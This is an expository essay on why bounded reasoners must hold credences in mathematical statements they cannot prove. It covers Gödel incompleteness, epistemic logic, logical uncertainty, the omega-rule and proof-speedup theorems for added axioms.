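# Why a bounded agent may need to believe theorems it cannot prove

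## What is logical omniscience, and why does no bounded agent have it?

A logically omniscient agent believes every logical consequence of what it believes, however many steps the derivation takes. No human being or computer program can do this, because each is a bounded agent, with limited time, limited memory and a fixed stock of axioms, the statements it accepts without proof. A bounded agent could work out some consequences of what it knows if it had enough time, but it will never work out most of them. This condition is called logical non-omniscience. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have worried about it since the middle of the twentieth century, mainly because the standard theories of belief describe only omniscient agents. Unlike those agents, a bounded agent must decide what to believe about mathematical statements that it has not proved and perhaps cannot prove.

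### Proof, Peano arithmetic and Gödel's theorem

Here, proving a statement means deriving it in a formal system, which consists of axioms and rules of inference for getting new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines, and a theorem is the last statement in such a list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a machine must be able to recognise the axioms and check each use of a rule, so checking a finished proof is routine. Finding a proof, however, is not routine. A system is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation. Consistency matters because any statement follows from a contradiction, so every statement is a theorem of an inconsistent system.

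The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, .... A handful of its axioms fix how "the next number", addition and multiplication behave. The rest are axioms of induction: if 0 has some property, and the next number has it whenever a given number does, then every number has it. There is one such axiom for each property that a formula of the language can express, so there are infinitely many, but a machine can still check whether a given sentence is one of them.

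Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936. In Rosser's form, any consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic has a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. Either that statement or its negation is true of the numbers, so at least one truth about numbers cannot be derived in the system. Gödel's method produces a specific example, a statement that every number has a certain property. Adding this statement to the axioms does not make the system complete, because the enlarged system has another statement that it can neither prove nor disprove.

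"Unprovable" always means unprovable from particular axioms by particular rules, since any statement is trivially provable in a system that has it as an axiom. The same encyclopedia entry warns against the common reading that some truths are unprovable in every system. Some theories are also complete. The arithmetic of addition without multiplication can prove or disprove every statement in its language, but Peano arithmetic cannot, and neither can the much stronger set theory that suffices for ordinary mathematics.

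### Belief as truth in every possible world

The best-known formal model of belief goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). It represents an agent's state of mind as a set of possible worlds, which are all the ways things could be as far as the agent can tell. The agent believes, or knows, whatever is true in all of them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), a woman named Zoe cannot see her yard. She can hear a hen there, and there may also be a dog, which never barks. This leaves two possible worlds, one with both animals and one with only the hen. Zoe knows there is a hen because it is in both worlds, but she doesn't know whether there is a dog because it is in only one.

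This model makes agents logically omniscient. Suppose that an agent believes A, and that B follows logically from A, meaning that B is true in every world where A is true. A is true in all of the agent's worlds, so B is too, and the agent therefore believes B. This holds however long the proof from A to B is. Klassen (2015), in *Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics*, simplifies the model so that each world is just a row in a truth table. He finds that believing some sentences then guarantees believing another exactly when the other follows from them in classical logic, so the model does not represent how difficult the reasoning is.

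This model gives absurd results for arithmetic. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, points out that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic would have to know all of its theorems. Yet Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, observe that first-year students can accept those axioms without believing Fermat's Last Theorem, which the axioms plausibly entail. Many philosophers also hold that mathematical truths are necessary, meaning true in every possible world. If so, an agent in this model believes every truth about numbers even without accepting any axioms, including the truths that, by Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

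Such an agent could never learn anything by thinking, which makes it an odd model of a reasoner. Parikh connects this with Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates questions a slave boy until the boy sees how to double the area of a square. Socrates concludes that the boy had the answer in him all along, but the boy's first two guesses were wrong, and he needed the questions. *On Logical Omniscience* (Dubucs, 1993) makes the same point about machines by noting that an omniscient agent has no use for computation.

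### Credences and the digits of pi

Degrees of belief allow for doubt, but coherent ones must still respect logical implication. An agent's credence in a statement is a number between 0 and 1, and its credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. One of those laws is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), because B holds in every case where A does and may hold in others too.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how this law rules out doubt about mathematical claims that can be proved or disproved. Suppose it is true that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. A long enough calculation would prove this without any other premise, so it follows from any statement, including 1+1=2. By the law above, a coherent agent must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1+1=2, so its credence must be 1. If the claim is false, the same reasoning applied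 to its negation gives a credence of 0. A coherent agent must have one of these two credences even if it hasn't done the calculation.

The British statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem long before. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) considers the claim that the millionth digit of pi is a 7. Nobody had calculated that far at the time, and he thought it natural, at least for betting, to assign a probability of about 1/10. His own theory, "in common with most other theories", required him to reject that judgment. He noted that applied mathematicians and chess players often assume a theorem is true because it very probably is and a proof would take too long. For instance, they stop a calculation when three successive terms of a convergent sequence are close together, trusting that the limit is near.

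Good weakened the axiom that equivalent statements must have the same probability, so that it applies only once "you" have *seen* that they are equivalent. An agent that bets at 1/10 on the digit is then unreasonable only if it keeps those odds after completing the calculation. The revised axiom permits a probability of 1/10, but it equally permits 9/10, and later proposals for probabilities without omniscience have had to deal with that.

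The classic defence of coherence has the same problem. It rests on the Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent considers fair but that together guarantee it a loss. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact the agent lacks to guarantee such a loss. Suppose an agent has credence 1/10 that a digit it hasn't calculated is a 7, and sells for ten cents a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. A bookmaker who has calculated that the digit is a 7 buys the ticket and is certain to gain ninety cents. By the classic standard, the agent was irrational to sell, though its only failing was not having calculated the digit.

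Nor can an agent assign intermediate credences to mathematical statements and keep the rest of probability theory unchanged. The discussion site LessWrong, in its entry on logical uncertainty, illustrates this with the googolth digit of pi, a googol being 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.5 to the digit being odd and 0.5 to its being even. One of these statements is false, and a false mathematical statement implies anything, including that the agent is about to win a billion dollars. Since P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B, the agent should be at least 50% sure of winning the billion, and should value that chance at half a billion dollars or more. This reverses the argument about 1+1=2, and it shows that an agent uncertain about the digit must give up some of the laws of probability, at least temporarily.

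### Doubt about the world and doubt about logic

The problem arises because probability theory developed around a different kind of ignorance. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Suppose you know exactly which program it runs. You may still be unsure of the output because you don't know the input, which someone set by a coin toss you didn't watch. You can't work out how the coin fell by thinking. You have to look, and Bayes' theorem then gives a rule for revising your credences.

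But you may also know the input, or know that there is none, and still be unsure of the output because you have not yet worked through the program. For example, the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. You already have all the information you need to calculate the answer, so more observation wouldn't help. This second kind of uncertainty, about what follows from things you already know, is called logical uncertainty.

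Most practical doubt is partly about the world and partly about what one's own beliefs imply. To test a hypothesis against a measurement, for example, a scientist has to know how probable the hypothesis makes that measurement, which depends on what the hypothesis implies. If she has not finished the derivation, she is unsure both about nature and about what her equations imply, but Bayes' theorem presupposes that she already knows what they imply.

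### Why real agents fall short

The most obvious obstacle is how long it can take to find a proof. In principle, an agent could eventually generate every theorem of Peano arithmetic by going through all finite sequences of statements in order of length, checking whether each is a proof, and writing down the last line of each one that is. But no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary sentence, whether this search will ever produce it. An agent that has searched for a million steps without success therefore has no general way to tell whether the proof is further on or does not exist.

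A calculation that is certain to end may still take too many steps to carry out. With known methods, computing the googolth digit of pi would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. The digit is derivable, in that a proof of its value exists, but no agent has the resources to find that proof.

Gödel's theorem adds a limit that more speed cannot remove. The logical consequences of the axioms of Peano arithmetic are exactly the statements provable from them, so an infinitely fast agent reasoning from those axioms would be logically omniscient about them, but it still could not derive the sentence that Gödel constructed. An agent may therefore be unable to prove a statement because it lacks time or because its axioms are too weak. Strictly speaking, only the lack of time makes it fall short of logical omniscience.

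### Repairs in epistemic logic

Epistemic logicians, who study the logic of knowledge and belief, have known about the problem from the beginning. Hintikka wrote in 1962 that a person who knows one thing may well fail to see that another follows from it. He first responded by reinterpreting the model as an account of what an agent could defend given what it knows, rather than what it actually has in mind. Few found that satisfactory. It labels the denial of a distant theorem "indefensible" when the agent lacks only computing power.

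In the 1970s Hintikka and others turned to impossible worlds. Suppose a student accepts the Peano axioms but has not noticed that a certain sentence follows from them. Her set of worlds can then include one in which the axioms are true and the sentence is false. No such world could exist, but she cannot tell that. Because the sentence is false in one of her worlds, she no longer counts as believing it. This approach has to specify which impossible worlds to allow. If all are allowed, she loses even the trivial consequences of her beliefs, and any restriction needs a justification. Dubucs adds that logicians explain "not" and "and" by their effect on truth across worlds, and that this explanation does not work in worlds where logic fails. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both of Hintikka's responses fail.

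Awareness logic, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in the 1980s, keeps the same worlds but adds a filter on what the agent knows. An agent *implicitly* knows everything that is true in all its worlds. It *explicitly* knows only those items of which it is also aware, and it can be aware of a statement without being aware of its consequences. The filter can therefore limit the agent's explicit knowledge as much as we like. Klassen objects that nothing in the logic determines what the agent is aware of. Parikh makes the more basic objection that people can be aware of a statement without knowing whether it is true, as mathematicians were with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

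The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed instead that an ordinary mind consists of several fragments, each with its own set of worlds, so a person can hold one premise in one fragment and another premise in a different one without putting them together. Bjerring and Tang answer that the problem of omniscience remains within each fragment. If a student has the axioms and the rules of inference in a single fragment, she has every theorem in that fragment too, and it is hard to believe that no student of arithmetic ever holds them all in one fragment.

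Probably the most natural repair is to include the work of reasoning in the definition. In the algorithmic knowledge approach, an agent has a procedure for answering questions, and it knows a statement if the procedure returns "yes". Klassen's related system sorts beliefs into levels, where level *k* contains whatever the agent could conclude with effort of at most *k*. He admits that his measure of effort is a poor match for what people find hard. Parikh objects to applying the idea to single statements, because if Goldbach's conjecture is true, then some sound system has it as an axiom, and its proof there is one line long. That objection seems less damaging for an agent whose axioms are fixed. The agent cannot switch to a more convenient system, and the shortest proof from its own axioms has a definite length.

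All of these repairs start with an agent that believes too much and remove some of its beliefs. Adding a world can only remove beliefs, because it adds a place where a sentence can be false, and a filter also only removes them. A sound procedure with a time limit returns some of the consequences of the axioms and nothing else. Removing beliefs is the right approach if real agents fall short of omniscience by believing too few consequences, which is the problem the repairs were meant to address.

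But real agents also believe statements they have not derived, which can be a fault or a strength. Mathematicians have believed Goldbach's conjecture for centuries without a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues report that they were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture when Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. The conjecture puts that distance at 2, which Zhang had not proved. Removing items from the list of what an agent has derived cannot produce such beliefs. They also come in degrees, because hardly anyone who trusts a conjecture trusts it as firmly as 1+1=2, and a model in which an agent either believes a sentence or does not cannot represent the difference.

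## How does being able to deduce a statement differ from being able to believe it?

An agent's axioms and rules of inference determine which statements it can derive in principle, and its time and memory determine which of those it can prove in practice. But it can attach a credence to any sentence it can write down, so it can believe any statement in its language. Which statements it does believe depends on how it forms its credences.

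Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, give the agent a set of rules R and a number n, and count a statement as a trivial consequence of its beliefs if n applications of the rules are enough to reach it. If n is 0, the agent can infer nothing. As n grows without limit, everything the rules yield comes within reach. The rules also limit what the agent can infer. An agent whose only rule is to infer "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q" can draw only that conclusion from those premises, however large n is.

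Bjerring and Skipper show that a bounded agent would be logically omniscient if it believed everything it could infer from its beliefs in n steps. Suppose that a student believes the Peano axioms and every one-step consequence of her beliefs. Take any theorem, even one whose proof is a million lines long. She believes the axioms, so she believes the first line that follows from them, then the next line, and so on down to the theorem. Bjerring and Skipper therefore distinguish what an agent believes from what it can infer. When somebody asks the student a question, she reasons for a few steps and reaches a new state with more beliefs.

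To believe statements it has not deduced, a reasoner must likewise separate belief from deduction. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that believes only what it has proved. It starts with credence 0 in every sentence, searches through all proofs, and raises its credence in a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof. In the limit it is certain of the provable sentences and no others. Until it finds a proof of a sentence or its negation, it gives both credence 0, which does not represent having no opinion well. At the other extreme, the online post *Non-axiomatic math reasoning with naive Bayes* sketches a reasoner that proves nothing and only collects corroboration for statements about the integers. According to the post, this reasoner would come to believe strongly in the Peano axioms, and Gödel's theorem would not limit it, because that theorem is about proofs. However, no computable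 function can estimate how long the reasoner would take to settle on the truth.

Everything an agent deduces from true axioms is true, but it can believe any falsehood it can state. Being able to believe many statements is therefore not an achievement in itself.

### Three ways of being unable to prove a statement

Sometimes a proof exists but takes too much computation to find, as with the googolth digit of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues use a more extreme case, the digits of pi at positions given by the fast-growing Ackermann function. On the usual definition, Ack(4,4) is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3, and even its digit count is too long to write down.

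In other cases the agent's axioms are too weak to prove a statement that a stronger theory can prove. Goodstein's theorem is an example. It concerns sequences that start with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The next term comes from changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1, the one after that from changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it grows enormously and reaches 0 only after a number of steps with more than 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every starting number leads to 0. His proof uses infinite ordinals, which set theory supplies, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that the theorem cannot be proved from the Peano axioms. For any *particular* starting number, Peano arithmetic does prove that the sequence reaches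 0, since the calculation itself is a proof.

There are also truths that no accepted theory proves. If you toss a fair coin a million times and record the results as a string of 0s and 1s, it is almost certainly true that no program shorter than 500,000 bits prints that string. There are fewer than 2^500,000 such programs and 2^1,000,000 possible strings, so the chance that the statement is false is below 1 in 2^500,000. But Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that for every consistent axiom system there is a length L such that the system cannot prove, of any particular string, that printing it takes a program longer than L bits. L depends on how long a program is needed to list the system's theorems, and for the theories that mathematicians use, it is far below 500,000. The statement about the coin tosses therefore almost certainly has no proof in any of those theories.

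A theorem is a theorem *of* some system, so an agent can fail to prove a theorem in two of these cases. The statement about the digit (or its negation) is a theorem of the agent's own axioms. Goodstein's result is a theorem of set theory, even though an agent with only the Peano axioms cannot derive it. The statement about the coin tosses is true, but it becomes a theorem only if someone takes it, or something equally strong, as an axiom.

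An agent that hasn't proved a statement usually can't tell whether a proof exists. Bjerring and Skipper say only that Goldbach's conjecture "may well" follow from the Peano axioms. It might instead need stronger axioms, have no proof in any accepted theory, or be false.

### A program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a program, prg, whose running time grows very fast. It takes a number and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the agent's axioms do not prove that it does so for every input.

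One such program takes input n, checks the first 2^n candidate proofs in Peano arithmetic, and outputs 3 if one of them ends in a contradiction and 0 otherwise. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program always outputs 0, but by another of Gödel's theorems Peano arithmetic cannot prove this.

An instance is a statement about prg on one input, such as "prg(7) is 0, 1 or 2". The generalisation is "for every x, prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2". To prove an instance, the agent runs the program. Each step is elementary arithmetic, so the complete record of the run is a proof, though perhaps a very long one. If the first instance takes a day to prove, the second ten days and the third a hundred, then at that rate the tenth takes a billion days. The tenth instance is still easy to write down, because it only has to name the program and the input.

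All the instances are therefore derivable, but together they don't amount to a proof of the generalisation, because a proof is a finite list. Suppose we gave the agent every instance as an extra axiom. Any proof it wrote could use only finitely many of them, and Peano arithmetic already proves each of those. The agent could replace those axioms with their proofs, leaving a proof from its original axioms. The extra axioms therefore give it no new theorems, and in particular they don't give it the generalisation.

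A finite proof about all numbers needs an argument that works for every number at once. Induction often supplies one by showing that the property passes from each number to the next. But a program's run on input 7 may have nothing in common with its run on input 8 except that both outputs are acceptable. The agent then has a separate reason for each number but no general argument that covers them all.

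We can also see the gap in the structures that the axioms describe. The Peano axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, but they are also true of "nonstandard" structures, which contain the ordinary numbers followed by further elements that behave like numbers. A statement is provable from the axioms exactly when it is true in every structure that satisfies them. Since the generalisation about prg is not provable, some structure has an element on which prg outputs, say, 3. We could never reach that element by counting up from 0, so the generalisation still holds there for every ordinary number.

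If prg is certain to halt, the generalisation is a Π1 sentence, which means that a finite computation can determine whether any given instance is true. Goldbach's conjecture is also Π1, because for any even number we can try all pairs of smaller primes. So is the statement about the coin tosses, if we take it to mean that, for any t, no short program prints the string within t steps. Goodstein's theorem does not have this form. Each of its instances is the claim that a sequence eventually reaches 0, and if a sequence never did, computing its terms would never reveal that.

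Checking instances can refute a Π1 sentence but can never establish one. A false Π1 sentence has a counterexample, and the calculation that exposes the counterexample is a disproof in Peano arithmetic. So any Π1 sentence that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove is true. A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is undecidable in this way would also show that it is true, though by an argument from outside Peano arithmetic.

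### The omega-rule

One could add the missing inference as a rule: from "0 has the property", "1 has the property", and so on for every number, infer "every number has the property". Logicians call this the omega-rule, and *A note on restriction rules* (2023) traces it to a paper by David Hilbert. *Proof Verification Can Be Hard!* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) explains that adding the rule to Peano arithmetic makes the theory complete, so every truth about numbers, including the generalisation about prg, becomes a theorem.

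No bounded agent can apply the rule, because the agent would have to prove infinitely many premises before drawing the conclusion. Checking the first billion instances of prg doesn't bring it any closer, since infinitely many remain.

A finite version of the rule looks more promising. Instead of infinitely many proofs, the agent supplies one machine that, given any number n, produces a proof that n has the property. The agent then infers from the machine that every number has the property. This restricted rule is also strong enough, as the logician Joseph Shoenfield observed that a constructive form of the omega-rule yields every arithmetical truth from the Peano axioms. The agent in our example already has such a machine, which only has to run prg on n and write down the steps.

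Someone must check that the machine works for *every* n, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord prove that no mechanical procedure can do this in general. Their proof uses the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will ever stop. They consider programs that output yes, output no, or run forever. For any such program and input, arithmetic has a sentence for each of the three outcomes, and exactly one of the sentences is true. With the restricted rule, the true one has a proof. If a machine could recognise every correct proof that uses the rule, it could search for proofs of all three sentences in parallel and would always find one, which would show whether the program halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no machine can determine this for all programs, so no machine can recognise all the correct proofs.

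The proof-writing machine succeeds on every input only if prg gives an acceptable output on every input, which is the generalisation the agent wanted to prove. So the agent could apply the restricted rule only if it was already entitled to the conclusion.

### Believing the instances, believing the generalisation, and adopting it

The agent can't deduce the generalisation about prg from its instances, but it still has to decide what to think about both. It might believe each instance as it comes up, giving a high credence to "prg(7) is 0, 1 or 2" when asked about input 7, and doing the same for inputs 8 and 1,000,000. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a way of forming credences that makes the agent confident of the nth instance by day n, for large enough n, even if the run that proves it will take far longer. The agent can do this without ever considering the generalisation as a sentence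 in its own right.

Believing the generalisation means having a high credence in one sentence about all inputs. The generalisation implies each instance, so a coherent agent cannot give it more credence than it gives any instance, and may give it much less. If an agent gives credence 0.999 to each of a thousand instances and treats them as independent, its credence that all thousand are true is only about 0.37. Usually it shouldn't treat them as independent, because a common cause, such as the way somebody wrote the program, may make them all true together. Its confidence in the generalisation then comes from what it thinks about that cause, not from combining its credences in the instances.

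Deducing a statement and believing it differ even for an agent with unlimited time to reason. In Garrabrant and colleagues' theory, the agent's credence in each instance of the generalisation about prg approaches 1, because each instance is a theorem. Its credence in the generalisation itself approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms prove neither the generalisation nor its negation. In the limit, the agent spreads its credence over all the consistent completions of its axioms, and in some of these prg outputs a 3 on a nonstandard element.

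An agent that *adopts* the generalisation adds it to its axioms and can then use it as a line in any proof. This lets the agent reach conclusions that it could not have derived before, or could have derived only by longer proofs. The agent also stops treating the generalisation as something that might be wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues include among the traditional requirements on good reasoning that an agent should not hold extreme beliefs about mathematics without a basis in proof. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the corresponding advice about probabilities "Cromwell's law". No evidence can make an ordinary Bayesian revise a credence of 1.

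A mistake therefore does much more damage after adoption. Suppose that prg outputs 3 on some enormous input. An agent with credence 0.99 in the generalisation will lose some bets, and if it ever completes that run it can drop its credence to 0. An agent that has adopted the generalisation as an axiom has inconsistent axioms from the moment of adoption, and can derive every statement from them, including 0 = 1, because Peano arithmetic proves the counterexample whether or not anyone has found it.

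The opposite mistake causes no contradiction. Suppose prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but an agent adopts the axiom that it outputs something else on some input. For any particular input, the agent can prove that this doesn't happen. Yet it will never derive a contradiction, because the original axioms and the false one are all true together in a nonstandard structure. An agent that relies on deduction to find its errors could therefore believe this one forever.

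A more cautious agent can use conditional credences, asking what it would believe supposing the generalisation is true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, by their standard, credences formed this way are as good as those of an agent whose deductive process lists the generalisation among its theorems. The agent can therefore explore the effects of adding the new axiom while keeping its doubts about it.

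### Is belief without proof only a guess?

A mathematician may accept all this and still refuse to call the unproved statements beliefs in any serious sense. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020) quotes George Pólya: "You have to guess a mathematical theorem before you can prove it". On the sceptical view, the statement is only a guess until someone proves it. A mathematician can use a guess to decide what to work on, but has no right to assert it. Putting a number on the guess is even worse on this view, because it suggests a chance process where there is none, since Prg either has a bad output or it doesn't. I. J. Good's weakened axioms seem to support the sceptic, since they allow an agent that has not calculated a digit of pi to give credence 9/10 to its being a 7 as readily as 1/10.

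The accuracy of a credence depends on whether the statement is true, not on whether anyone has proved it. A common measure of error squares the difference between the credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 distant digits of pi are 7s. An agent that gives credence 1/10 to "this digit is a 7" every time has an average squared error of 0.09, while an agent that gives 9/10 every time has an average of 0.73. Good's axioms permit both policies, even though the first is much more accurate.

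The measure also penalizes an agent that refuses to believe anything without proof. While the runs of prg are unfinished, a reasoner that gives credence 0 to every unproved sentence has an error of 1 on every instance, the worst possible score. Credence 1/2 throughout would give an error of 0.25, and credence 0.99 would give 0.0001. Credence 0 in a true statement is inaccurate, even if the agent has reason to be cautious about what it *asserts*.

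Bets give another way to judge credences. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, models fair bets on unproved mathematical statements and also considers markets whose traders have limited computing power. He notes that some subjectivity would be inherent in Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous" proofs, which would establish a result with less than certainty. This seems right, and it partly supports the sceptic, since two careful agents may disagree about an unproved statement without either making a logical error. But such disagreement doesn't make all credences equally good, just as disagreement about tomorrow's weather doesn't make all forecasts equally good.

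When a long calculation finishes, everyone can see whose credence was closer, but scoring can never show this for a true Π1 sentence that no accepted theory proves. If the sentence were false, a counterexample might turn up, but the only sign of its truth is that none does. We can then judge an agent only by its record on statements that somebody did settle, including instances of the same generalisation, and no proof establishes whether that record is a guide to the unsettled cases. But the sceptic also relies on unproved belief. The Peano axioms have only the trivial one-line proofs that any axiom has, so a mathematician who trusts a theorem because it follows from them already believes a great many generalisations for some reason other than a derivation.

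## What does an agent gain from a true generalisation it cannot derive?

An agent that adopts a generalisation as an axiom gains shorter proofs as well as new theorems. For a bounded agent the shorter proofs can matter just as much, since in practice it cannot prove a theorem whose shortest proof is too long for it to find.

Kurt Gödel announced the first theorem about such shortening in 1936. It compares systems of arithmetic of different orders. First-order arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, has variables only for numbers, second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, third-order adds them for sets of those sets, and so on. Each system proves some statements that the one below it cannot, but the theorem is about statements that both can prove. Pakhomov (2020), in *Speedups for elementary geometry and Presburger arithmetic*, measures the length of a proof by its number of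 symbols. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some statements about numbers have a proof of length k in the higher system but no proof of length f(k) or less in the lower one. If f(k) is 2^k and such a statement has a 300-symbol proof in the higher system, every proof in the lower system has more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. Gödel gave no proof, but according to Cavagnetto, in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*, Rohit Parikh, Jan Krajíček and Samuel Buss later supplied proofs.

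### One new axiom is enough

Moving up an order adds a lot of new machinery, but *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms* (Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, 1971) shows that adding a single sentence can shorten proofs in the same way. Let T be a theory and φ a sentence, and suppose that T plus not-φ is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it follows from T and not-φ. Then for every computable function f, some theorem of T has a proof of some length k from T plus φ but no proof of length f(k) or less from T alone.

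*The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak, 1998) proves this by contradiction in a few lines. Suppose there were a computable f such that every theorem of T with a proof of length k from T plus φ also had a proof of length at most f(k) from T alone. We can assume f never decreases, because otherwise we could replace f(k) by the largest of f(0), f(1), ..., f(k).

A sentence ψ follows from T plus not-φ exactly when T alone proves "φ or ψ", because deriving ψ from the assumption that φ is false amounts to showing that at least one of the two is true.

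In T plus φ, the sentence "φ or ψ" has a very short proof. We write down the axiom φ and infer "φ or ψ" by elementary logic. The length k of this proof depends only on the lengths of φ and ψ, so we can calculate it. If T proves "φ or ψ", then by our assumption it has a proof with at most f(k) symbols. Only finitely many strings are that short, so a program can check them all. ψ follows from T plus not-φ exactly when one of these strings is a proof of "φ or ψ" in T. The program would therefore decide what follows from T plus not-φ. But that theory is undecidable, so no such f exists.

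Every sentence φ that Peano arithmetic cannot prove meets the condition, including the generalisation about prg. If Peano arithmetic does not prove φ, then Peano arithmetic plus not-φ is consistent, and every consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic is undecidable. Adding φ as an axiom therefore shortens the proofs of some of Peano arithmetic's theorems by more than any computable function can bound. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) verifies a version of this result in Lean, a computer program that checks every step of a proof. *Speedup for Presburger Arithmetic* (Daoud and Pakhomov, 2025) notes that the result holds even for theories built on Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction axioms.

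### Trivial theorems and false axioms

This theorem is of limited use to an agent because its proof only shows that sentences of the form "φ or ψ" get shorter proofs. Such a sentence may interest an agent that doubts φ. Once the agent accepts φ as an axiom, the sentence follows trivially and gives no information about ψ, so the agent no longer has a reason to prove it, even though doing so now takes far less work.

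The theorem also applies when φ is false. Peano arithmetic neither proves nor disproves the generalisation about prg, so φ can be its negation, the false claim that prg has a bad output on some input. Adding this false claim also shortens the proofs of some theorems of Peano arithmetic beyond any computable bound. Those theorems are true, because Peano arithmetic proves them without the false claim, but the agent has no general way to distinguish them from the other statements it can now derive.

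Carl (2014), in *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms*, uses a theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski to show that no program can take any proof from T plus φ and determine whether T alone proves the conclusion. If one could, we could list all proofs from T plus φ with at most k symbols, keep the conclusions that T proves, and search for a proof of each from T alone, knowing that the search would succeed. The length of the longest proof we found would give a computable bound, for each k, on how long the proofs from T need to be. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski showed that no such bound exists. So an agent with a short proof from φ cannot in general tell whether it needed φ.

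If φ and the axioms of T are true, everything the agent derives from them is true, including claims that something exists or that a program halts. If φ is false but consistent with Peano arithmetic, the agent can still trust any Π1 sentence it derives. Peano arithmetic disproves every false Π1 sentence, so deriving one would mean that the agent's axioms were inconsistent. But the agent can no longer trust its conclusions about existence or halting. For example, an agent that adopts the false axiom "some proof in Peano arithmetic ends in a contradiction" can derive that a search for such a proof will end. If it then runs the search, it will wait forever.

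### Theorems worth shortening

The consistency statement of Peano arithmetic gives better examples. Its instance for n is that no proof with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, which is useful to an agent that plans to rely on proofs of up to a billion symbols. Every instance can be proved in Peano arithmetic by checking the finitely many candidates, and *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) describes shorter proofs whose length grows only polynomially with n. But Pudlak proves that the length of even the shortest proofs must grow at least as fast as n^ε, for some fixed ε greater than 0. An agent that has the whole consistency statement as an axiom can derive the instance by substituting n, which takes about as many symbols as n has digits.

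The gap widens if we describe a large number by a fast-growing function instead of writing out its digits. For example, a tower of n 2s is 65,536 for n = 4 and 2^65,536 for n = 5. With the consistency statement as an axiom, the shortest proof that the theory has no proof of a contradiction shorter than the tower still has a length of order log n. Without that axiom, the length grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the tower. Pudlak's theorem covers every increasing function that the theory can prove is defined for every input, provided that the theory can efficiently verify the function's values.

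Saitou and Noguchi verified another extreme case. They number all proofs and construct a sentence G, which amounts to "no proof of G has a number below b", where b is enormous. G is true, and Peano arithmetic proves it, but every proof has a number of at least b. An agent that takes the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom can establish G with a short argument. If G were false, it would have a proof numbered below b, and Peano arithmetic could prove that this proof exists, so it would prove both G and its negation.

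None of these sentences would appear in an ordinary textbook. Pudlak admits that logicians can prove that a statement needs a long proof only if the statement is artificial or the system is very weak. As an example of a natural statement in a strong system, he imagines someone showing that standard set theory has no feasible proof of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Adding the consistency of set theory as an axiom could still allow a short proof, but nobody knows whether it would.

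Daoud and Pakhomov give an example with a more ordinary meaning, in the arithmetic of addition without multiplication. One set of axioms for this theory includes induction. Another replaces induction with a separate axiom for each prime p, stating that every number leaves a remainder between 0 and p − 1 when divided by p. Both sets prove the same theorems. One of these theorems is that every number can be divided, with remainder, by every number up to 2^(2^n). With induction, it has a proof of length polynomial in n. Without induction, any proof needs an axiom for a divisor that grows doubly exponentially with n, and that axiom alone is too long for a polynomial-length proof. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (2026) shows, however, that the saving is limited here, because even without induction every true sentence has a proof of at most triply exponential length.

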